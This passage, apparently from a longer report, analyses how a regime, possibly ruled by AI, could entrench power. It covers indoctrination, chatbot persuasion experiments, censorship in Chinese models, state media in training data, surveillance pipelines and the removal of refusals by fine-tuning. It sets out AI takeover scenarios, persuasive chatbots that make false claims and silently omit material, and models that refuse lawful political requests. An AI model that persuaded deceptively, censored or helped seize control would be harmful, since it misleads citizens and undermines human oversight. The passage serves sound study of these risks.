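Forced schooling can also strengthen the identity it is meant to erase. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their elementary schools. The economist Vasiliki Fouka compared German-Americans in Ohio and Indiana who were young enough to be affected by the ban with older ones, and with people of the same ages in neighbouring states without a ban.

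Fouka found in a 2020 article that the affected children were more likely to marry other German-Americans and gave their own children more distinctly German names. They were also less likely to volunteer for the American army in the Second World War. She thinks parents who saw the schools attacking their culture made more effort to teach it at home.

German-American parents could do this fairly safely. They had their own churches and clubs, and the Supreme Court struck down such bans in 1923. A successor regime can punish parents, as Russia has threatened to do in occupied Ukraine. Fouka's study shows how families respond when they are free to resist. When they aren't, the backlash may be weaker or just better hidden.

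### What indoctrination changes best

Indoctrination seems to work best on children, over several years, when it builds on something their parents already partly believe. It can shift students' opinions about things they have little direct experience of, such as how honest distant officials are. It is much less effective at changing adults' convictions or people's sense of which nation or religion they belong to. It is also less effective when it contradicts people's daily experience, as it did in East Germany.

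For a new ruler, the main problem with indoctrination through schools is that it is slow. A child who starts school in the year of the takeover won't be old enough to join a rebellion, or refuse to, for about a decade, and most of the dangers a successor regime faces come sooner. Paglayan therefore expects rulers to invest in schooling only if they think they will last long enough to benefit. An AI ruler that did not age, or a human ruler kept safe by machines, could wait for a generation that had grown up entirely under the regime.

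Automated teachers would also help a regime that couldn't recruit enough loyal local people to teach, a problem Russia had in occupied Ukraine. Chatbots that can answer each person's objections might persuade adults who wouldn't be persuaded by a lecture.

The content would be harder to get right. The Nazis could build on decades of organised antisemitism, but few people have grown up wanting machines to rule them. An AI regime might do better to start from a common suspicion, such as that human politicians are corrupt. It would still have to compete with parents, who in eastern Germany seem to have passed on their views long after the state that shaped those views had disappeared.

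## Language models as tools of persuasion and censorship

A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots that run on such models, like ChatGPT, can argue with millions of people separately, for as long as each person keeps replying. A textbook gives every student the same chapter and can't respond to a student's doubts. Thought reform gave each doubter individual attention, but it needed interrogators, guards and cellmates.

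People also use chatbots to look things up. Someone who asks why bread has become so expensive, or what happened at a demonstration, often gets one answer where a search engine would have offered several. Whoever controls the chatbot can make it give the official answer, omit embarrassing facts or refuse to reply.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

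Talking to a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. The researchers also tested what makes some models more persuasive than others:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
| Sending whichever reply a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
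| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The small gain from tailoring is surprising, because personalised propaganda is one of the most common fears about AI. But the models had only a person's existing views and a few details such as age and political party, and tailoring might help more if they also had a secret police file.

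A ruler wouldn't need the most advanced AI to persuade people. Choosing the best of several replies made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as GPT-4o, an older model. The ruler's opponents could do the same if they had computers and a way to reach people.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and many of these claims were wrong. Fact-checking rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Making false claims doesn't seem to be what made it persuasive, since one model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make up information. They estimate that a chatbot with every persuasive advantage they tested would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they started out disagreeing. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

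### Chatbots against professional persuaders

A regime that already employs propagandists gains from a chatbot only if the chatbot is cheaper or better than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

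| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't clearly help.

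The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This makes the result less impressive as a display of rhetorical skill, but a ruler would have no reason to impose such limits on his chatbot. The experiments also involved only strangers typing to each other, so they can't show whether a chatbot would be more persuasive than a teacher or priest whom people have known for years.

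In a separate experiment, the AI and a team of canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, relative to donations from people who had talked about something unrelated. The AI can therefore influence what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when very little is at stake.

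### How long it lasts, and who listens

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 preprint, the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

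These people had also agreed to take part for pay, whereas a propagandist outside a survey first has to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. It concludes that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracies because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them. The Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news were similarly uninterested.

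A successor regime could reach people who would not choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. It could make these conversations part of the school day, or put its message into an assistant that people already use to fill in forms and do their homework.

### What Chinese chatbots won't say

China has gone furthest in writing political limits into the rules for chatbots. Measures issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before launching a service that could sway public opinion. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

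Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, a hundred times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Chinese models also gave some false answers. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

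The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability can't explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove it.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covers a much wider range of topics and puts DeepSeek's refusal rate below 3%, lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The topics DeepSeek refused most included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

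Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated these political limits more precisely in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models were about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than when it was abroad. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

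The researchers also varied whether a request supported the government and whether it involved mobilising other people. The table gives the share that the Chinese models refused, across Chinese, foreign and fictional settings:

| | Only expresses an opinion | Mobilises people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
| Opposes the government | 42% | 66% |

Mobilisation mattered more than opposition. Kuran's account of how protests grow gives a ruler good reason to worry about mobilisation. Even people in a loyal crowd get practice in gathering without being told to.

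Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors concentrated on posts that could help people organise and left much harsh criticism online, where officials could learn from it. The models are less selective, since they also refuse 42% of requests that only criticise a government. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies find it safer to block too much than to risk a penalty. A ruler may therefore lose some of the complaints that would have warned him of trouble, unless he reads the questions people ask the models.

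Omissions are harder for a chatbot's users to notice than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 seldom refused outright, but that its answers left out sensitive material that had appeared in its step-by-step reasoning. Someone who saw only the answer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

Russian chatbots also refuse many political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates when researchers asked GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russian about political figures. Some of the responses it counts as refusals may just mean that a model didn't recognise the person.

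### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots that it doesn't control, because their makers train them on text from the internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public collection of Chinese training text for passages from articles that the Communist Party had scripted or had distributed through its study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.6% of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

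The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open American model, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues asked them political questions in English and in the languages of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a later test with GPT-5.5. The pattern is only a correlation, and people in such countries may also write more favourably about their rulers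 out of fear. But the Llama experiment makes it plausible that state media is part of the explanation.

The problem is worst in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media account for as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of many of the people China detained in Xinjiang. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when people in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, chatbots that search the web cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. State outlets received about the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received much less, possibly in part because they more often charge for their articles.

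Developers can filter such material out, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing with Russian state propaganda. A successor regime that ruled one country could ban foreign models filtered in this way, and if it ruled the world, there would be no foreign developers.

### From one conversation to a monopoly

The persuasion experiments tested the effect of one or a few conversations on British volunteers, who could read whatever they liked afterwards. A successor regime could control schools, news and chatbots together for years, and nobody has run an experiment on that.

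A monopoly might make persuasion much stronger because the regime could repeat it. Suppose each conversation moves someone 12 points and 40% of any shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, the total shift would approach 12/(1 − 0.4), or 20 points. With one a week, about 80% of the shift would survive until the next conversation, and the total would approach 12/(1 − 0.8), or 60 points. This surely overstates the effect, because it assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, when people get bored and those who already agree have little room to move. Whether repeated conversations add up matters more here than how persuasive any single one is, and the 2026 preprint lists this as an open question.

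A monopoly would also remove the people who correct false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. In an open society, they might later read something that contradicted the false claims.

But people may discount what a chatbot tells them if they know whom it serves. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points when they received no warning and by 13.1 points when a label told them it was AI, which nearly all of them had realised anyway. When people also saw its instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

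That is the best experimental evidence for discounting, but it also shows that discounting has limits. People who had just read that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them still changed their views half as much as the others did. People can also suspect that a source is wrong without knowing what is true. The Beijing students who were paid to read foreign news presumably knew that their government controlled the Chinese media, yet the foreign news still lowered their trust in it. If they had already been discounting official news completely, they would have had less to learn.

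A monopoly over chatbots would therefore probably strengthen indoctrination, but, as with schools, mostly on matters that people can't check for themselves, such as what other people think. A chatbot that told every unhappy citizen that hardly anyone else was unhappy could keep people from protesting without changing their opinion of the ruler.

People might be more suspicious of a chatbot if AI systems ruled openly, because its answers would obviously be the government's. But a human dictator could keep a familiar commercial assistant running under its old name and change only a few of its answers. If it still gave good advice about medicine and homework, its users would have little reason to doubt its answers about politics.

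## Surveillance and enforcement without human agents

Some people will oppose a ruler however well he controls what they read and hear. Rulers have dealt with these opponents through soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

### When soldiers and police refuse

East Germany's government fell even though it was well informed. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. The authorities knew a large march was coming in Leipzig on 9 October and assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen to stop it.

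Some militiamen failed to report for duty. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The crowd was far larger than the authorities had expected. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and the security forces pulled back while he waited for an answer. Egon Krenz, the politburo member responsible for security, approved the decision after most of the march had passed. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

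On 19 August 1991, a group that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, held out in the parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. When the order came to attack, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the building, and several senior generals stalled. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August, and the coup collapsed.

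China's leaders overcame similar refusals two years earlier. In May 1989, crowds in Beijing blocked the first troops sent to enforce martial law, and Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The leadership replaced him and brought in units from across the country. On the night of 3 June, these units and the 38th shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand. A military court sent Xu to prison.

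A refusal therefore protects people only if it spreads faster than the ruler can replace those who refuse. China's leaders had two weeks to find willing troops, while Hackenberg had a few hours. Soldiers refuse partly out of conscience and partly because they want to end up on the winning side.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out their orders, and humans are often unwilling to be that cruel. He thinks AI could remove this limit.

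### From camera to arrest

A ruler who wanted to do without human agents would have to automate five steps: collecting data, identifying people, predicting who will cause trouble, deciding what to do about them and using force. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from six countries, and its evidence suggests that governments have gone much further in automating data collection and identification than the use of force. Six cases can't represent every system in use, and little is public about how most of them were built or tested. Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that the researchers found more technical detail on China's policing platform in Xinjiang than on a private American company's licence-plate readers.

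**Collecting data.** The company Flock Safety has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, connected to state and national databases. IJOP, a surveillance platform in Xinjiang, combines medical, biometric, location and utility records with data from databases of second-hand cars.

Until recently, governments collected far more data than they could read. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after the Snowden leaks of 2013, America's National Security Agency struggled to show Congress what its mass surveillance had achieved. Its best example was an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that existing language models could sort through this much data in real time and advise police on whom to arrest. His account of how this might happen in an American city is hypothetical, but he says all the technology in it is already in use.

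Some information still has to come from people, because a camera can show who enters a flat but not what they talk about inside. In an interview with China Books Review (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes informants whom Chinese beat police call their "ears and eyes". Some report ordinary crime, while others watch dissidents, underground churches or followers of the banned Falun Gong movement.

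**Identifying people.** Thirteen British police forces use vans with live facial recognition. Moscow introduced Sfera to let metro passengers pay with their faces, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Officers still have to find and stop anyone the software identifies.

**Predicting dissent.** The methods used to predict dissent are much cruder than the cameras that supply their data. Sania and colleagues report that IJOP used simple rules, not machine learning, to determine whom to detain. Officials could record, for example, whether someone had donated to a mosque. Moscow police arrested past protesters before major holidays, which requires little more than a list of names.

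Amsterdam tried a more sophisticated system, SlimmeCheck, to predict welfare fraud. In tests it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and the city dropped it after a series of bias audits. It is the only one of the six systems that a government is known to have formally dismantled. Few regimes that seize power by force would commission such audits.

The Israeli military's Lavender system recommended people in Gaza as targets. The military says analysts checked each recommendation against international law. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, although about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Lavender may no longer be in use.

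*Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid et al., 2025) describes modern surveillance systems as having no human in the loop. The use of Lavender, Israeli targeting software, suggests that a human may be present but do almost no checking. That person gives little protection to the people the software selects, but their presence matters to a ruler because even someone who approves a target every 20 seconds can refuse or tell others about the system. The public learned about Lavender largely because Israeli intelligence officers described it to journalists.

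**Using force.** None of the six systems arrests anyone. Amodei imagines swarms of millions or billions of autonomous armed drones that could follow every citizen, but acknowledges that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. Killing a protester from the air is also simpler than searching a house or guarding a prison. Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) that autocrats with excellent surveillance still depend on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey. The Stasi's experience in 1989 supports this argument.

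Well before robots can replace police officers, a ruler could get part of the benefit of automation by using AI to watch his own enforcers. In the same issue of the Journal of Democracy, Nagawa warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out officials who deliberately delay orders or leak information. With the same tools, Leipzig's commanders might have learned which militiamen planned to stay at home. If so, such surveillance could make refusal much rarer.

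A successor regime may not have to build its own surveillance systems. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they gained control of biometric databases that foreign governments had helped set up. Someone who seized power in a rich democracy would find far more such systems in place.

### What surveillance has done in China

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that better surveillance leads a dictator to arrest radicals and cut public services. Without surveillance, he can't tell committed radicals from moderates who are merely dissatisfied, so he funds services that keep the moderates content and leave the radicals with few followers. Once he can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than funding the services.

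Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Chinese counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that did not. Counties with the system held more political prisoners, and they spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

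This finding weakens the hope that a better-informed dictator will be gentler. Selective repression imprisons fewer innocent people, but in Xu's account it also leads to worse services for everyone else. Counties that expected trouble may have adopted the system sooner, though the results held when Xu used several methods to account for this.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. To test whether it worked, they compared how much unrest followed weather that tends to bring people out to protest. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already built up more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of government had no such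 effect, which makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects richer or more modern cities.

Weather is an imperfect tool here too, and the unrest data come from news reports, which may miss protests that the authorities kept out of the news. Still, the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest is the best available evidence that surveillance AI has a practical effect beyond impressing officials. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

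They also found that police agencies with more facial recognition hired fewer new staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is compatible with Xu's finding that security spending rose, since cameras and analysts cost money. It also means a ruler can gradually reduce his dependence on ordinary policemen without announcing that he is replacing them.

Police spending on repression also helped companies develop better technology. Two years after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software products, including products for ordinary customers. Winning such a contract tripled the likelihood that the company would start exporting.

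Surveillance has not stopped every protest. In November 2022, people across China demonstrated against the government's strict Covid controls, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that the protests happened despite heavy censorship. Police then used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters, which helped the authorities punish them.

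### A million people and a thousand dissidents

Suppose a ruler governs a million people, of whom 1,000 are dissidents, and uses a detector that flags 99% of dissidents and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 dissidents and 9,990 of the other 999,000 people. About 91% of the 10,980 people flagged would therefore not be dissidents.

If p is the share of dissidents in the population, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of innocent people it flags, the chance that an accused person really is a dissident is:

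ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, f matters far more than s:

| Detector | Dissidents accused | Innocent people accused | Share of accused who are dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |
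| Two separate 99% and 1% tests, both positive | 980 | 100 | 91% |

Improving a test until it catches every dissident barely makes its flags more reliable. Adding a second source of data helps much more, but only if the two sources make unrelated mistakes. If the first test flags a man because he shares a flat with a dissident, a second test based on phone locations will probably flag him too.

The ruler also has to know how accurate his detector is, which is difficult when the people it is meant to find are hiding. If his interrogators can make almost anyone confess, the detector will seem to be right almost every time. If he then trains the next version on those confessions, it will learn to find people who resemble previous prisoners.

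Yang calls a version of this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment change their behaviour, so the data contain less information about what they think. Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment on Chinese censorship. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more prior censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell most in crises, when people suddenly revealed their real views, and more data did not easily solve the problem.

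Detecting a forbidden post is a different task from detecting a dissident, and language models have improved greatly since then. A regime can also train its systems on data from freer countries, but if it ruled the whole world, it would eventually have no freer countries to provide new data.

### Would the errors stop a ruler?

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, base their argument on errors like these. Any predictive system needs a threshold above which it labels someone a risk. If the ruler sets it low, he punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if he sets it high, he misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that more data or better engineering won't remove it.

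Anastasopoulos and Lian think China is going through cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening. Since March 2022, the government has required large online platforms to register their recommendation algorithms and report changes, so it now supervises the algorithms' settings as well as their results. Beijing judges local officials on keeping order, which gives them reason to be overzealous and to manipulate the figures. To avoid surveillance, citizens wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. When controls go too far, as Anastasopoulos and Lian think they did under the Covid policy, Beijing retreats.

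Amodei thinks an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields could read all the world's electronic communications and perhaps list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could then find groups of disloyal people and suppress them before they grew. The failures of today's systems don't refute his warning, because it is about future AI, which he thinks could arrive within a few years.

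The Covid protests are limited evidence for the calibration dilemma because the policy confined whole neighbourhoods to their homes, whether or not any software had singled out the people in them. We can learn a lot from the protests about the dangers of indiscriminate control, but little about how people would react to a precise system that made occasional mistakes.

Nine in ten of the people arrested using this detector are innocent, which would be intolerable in a court. On Kalyvas's account of selective punishment, the detector should still deter people from joining the opposition, because a dissident has a 99% chance of arrest and everyone else has a 1% chance.

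The ruler also doesn't have to arrest everyone above a single threshold. Stasi officers could not have followed 10,980 new suspects closely, but software could read their messages for another six months and pass on only the worst cases. He would still make mistakes, but far fewer of them would turn a loyal family against him.

How much the remaining mistakes hurt him depends on who makes the arrests. Some of the 9,990 innocent people will have brothers and cousins in the police, and an angry policeman can ignore dissent or change sides. If machines make the arrests, that danger disappears. A ruler with fully automated police could therefore probably tolerate the calibration dilemma, which is a serious problem for one with human police.

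Amodei's claim that AI could compile a list of secret dissenters is the most doubtful part of his argument. Reading what people write mostly requires access and computing power. Working out what they think but never express is harder, and nobody has shown that it can be done reliably across a population, especially one that knows it is being watched.

A ruler may not need the list, though, if people believe he has it. In the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos calls this the "panopticon bluff" and says fear weakens once people realise how easily they can evade the system. That is plausible, but somebody has to test the system first, and a ruler can sustain the bluff by punishing a few of those who try. Opponents could also use AI to organise. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* mentions hopes that tools such as ChatGPT might undermine dictatorships.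 Amodei answers that ordinary people won't have access to AI as powerful as the government's.

### Machines that refuse

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, its developers could try to make it able to refuse orders, as people in those jobs can. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, explicitly sets out how its AI model Claude should behave in such cases and more generally. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

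Under the constitution, the legitimacy of power depends on how people acquire it, whether they can still be held to account, and how openly they act. The constitution flatly forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude has to use its judgement. If it refused too readily, it might fail a lawful government during a real emergency, but plotters could also get its help by lying about who was staging the coup.

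*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a narrower standard. It argues that developers should design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal orders so that officials can't use them as henchmen. Laws are more specific than legitimacy, and courts can settle disputes about them. But a successor regime writes its own laws. A law-following system might refuse to help Forethought's fictional Dr Reeves surround the White House, then obey him once he had a compliant legislature.

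A more basic objection to both proposals is that whoever controls a model's training can remove the refusal. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, by training it further on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Later models may be harder to alter through a company's public service, but someone who has the model itself can retrain it as often as they like. In its constitution, Anthropic also instructs Claude not to resist retraining, even if it disagrees, because a model that resisted its developers could be dangerous in other ways. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, not every specialised model the company may build.

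Retraining a military model takes time, and someone has to do it. In a coup that depends on speed, a delay of a few days could matter as much as it did in Leipzig and Moscow. If several institutions had to approve any change to the model, plotters would have to deceive or recruit more people. Amodei similarly warns against leaving a drone army with too few "fingers on the button".

When Xu Qinxian refused, China's leaders could replace him because other commanders were willing to go. If every drone ran the same AI model and that model refused, a ruler would have no willing unit to send instead. But once the ruler had retrained the model, every drone would obey, and none would hesitate in front of a crowd.

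This makes refusal a better defence against a takeover than against the regime that follows it. A ruler who already controls the computers and the engineers has time to retrain his models or build new ones that don't refuse. In an AI takeover, a safeguard against human orders would not help. People would have to rely on the systems' own unwillingness to take power, which would already have failed.

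## Whether a ruler who needs no people would still repress them

Automated police and armies would make repression easier and safer for a ruler, but they would also take away many of his reasons for it. Most of the rulers described so far repressed people because they feared a coup, an uprising or the return of the old regime. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would gain little by frightening people, or by keeping them healthy, educated or fed.

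### What a ruler pays for support

Selectorate theory is a way of working out whom a ruler has to please and what that means for everyone else. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate (of size S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition (of size W) is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. W is about half the voters in a simple two-party democracy, but it may be a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

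A ruler can reward his coalition with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, or with private rewards that go only to its members. Suppose a ruler of 20 million people has $100 million to spend. He could build clinics worth $50 to each person, or he could share the money among his supporters. The clinics would bring benefits of $1 billion, ten times what they cost. But his supporters care about their own share, so they prefer cash whenever W is below 2 million:

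| Supporters he needs (W) | Cash for each supporter | Value of the clinics to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $20 | $50 | Clinics |
| 2 million | $50 | $50 | Either |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $50 | Cash |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | Cash |
| 10 | $10 million | $50 | Cash |

The size of the selectorate matters because it determines how easily a ruler can replace his supporters. A challenger who took power would pick his own coalition, and each current member's chance of a place in it would be roughly W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. Suppose a dictator pays each of his 1,000 supporters $100,000 a year. If he chose them from a ruling party of a million people, each has a 0.1% chance of keeping that income under a challenger, and that chance is worth about $100 a year. If he had to choose them from 2,000 army officers,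 the chance is 50% and is worth $50,000 a year. He therefore has to pay the officers much more to keep them loyal.

As AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, W would fall towards one, leaving only the ruler. If he still depended on ten engineers, those ten could become extremely rich. Once he depended on nobody, he would not have to buy support, and the theory would no longer predict how he would spend his money.

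He would then build the clinics only if he cared enough about other people. Every dollar he spends on the clinics brings others ten dollars of benefit, so he would have to value a dollar's benefit to a stranger at more than ten cents to himself. If automation made him so rich that an extra dollar mattered only a thousandth as much to him, that threshold would fall to a hundredth of a cent. The automation that ended his need for people could therefore also make the cost of treating them well negligible to him.

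The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's results disappear once researchers properly account for how democratic each country is. Sharing the same money among fewer people still gives each of them more, but members of real coalitions also care about things other than money.

### States that live on oil

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff the government. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. If AI produced most of the wealth and did most of the state's work, that reason would weaken, even in a democracy.

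A state could stop depending on its people without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't, so each would have a reason to hand more work to AI. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would protect people's incomes. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then rely for money on a state that no longer depended on them.

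The main existing example of a government that depends less on its people is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. It has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, oil-rich dictatorships have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make a country more authoritarian. Ross's finding may therefore depend on conditions since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

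Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. In Equatorial Guinea, large offshore fields began producing in the 1990s and made the country, on paper, one of the richest in Africa. President Teodoro Obiang, who had taken power in a coup in 1979, kept jailing opponents, and childhood vaccination rates remained among the lowest in the world. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care, charges them no income tax and employs most of those who work.

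Kuwait doesn't fit well with the view that states look after the people they need. Foreigners do most of the work in its private sector, but they have few rights and the government can deport them. The government needs workers, but it can easily replace any particular worker, much as a dictator with a large selectorate can replace his supporters. Citizens are harder to ignore because they could cause political trouble. Fear of unrest can also explain some of the public services that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to the state's need for its people. They cite Paglayan's work on mass schooling, but in her account governments built schools largely because they feared rebellious peasants.

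Oil states are therefore only a partial guide to rule with AI. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil-rich ruler still has reason to be generous, because the ruler needs guards and the subjects could revolt. A ruler with an automated army might have neither of these reasons.

### Would secure power make a human ruler kinder?

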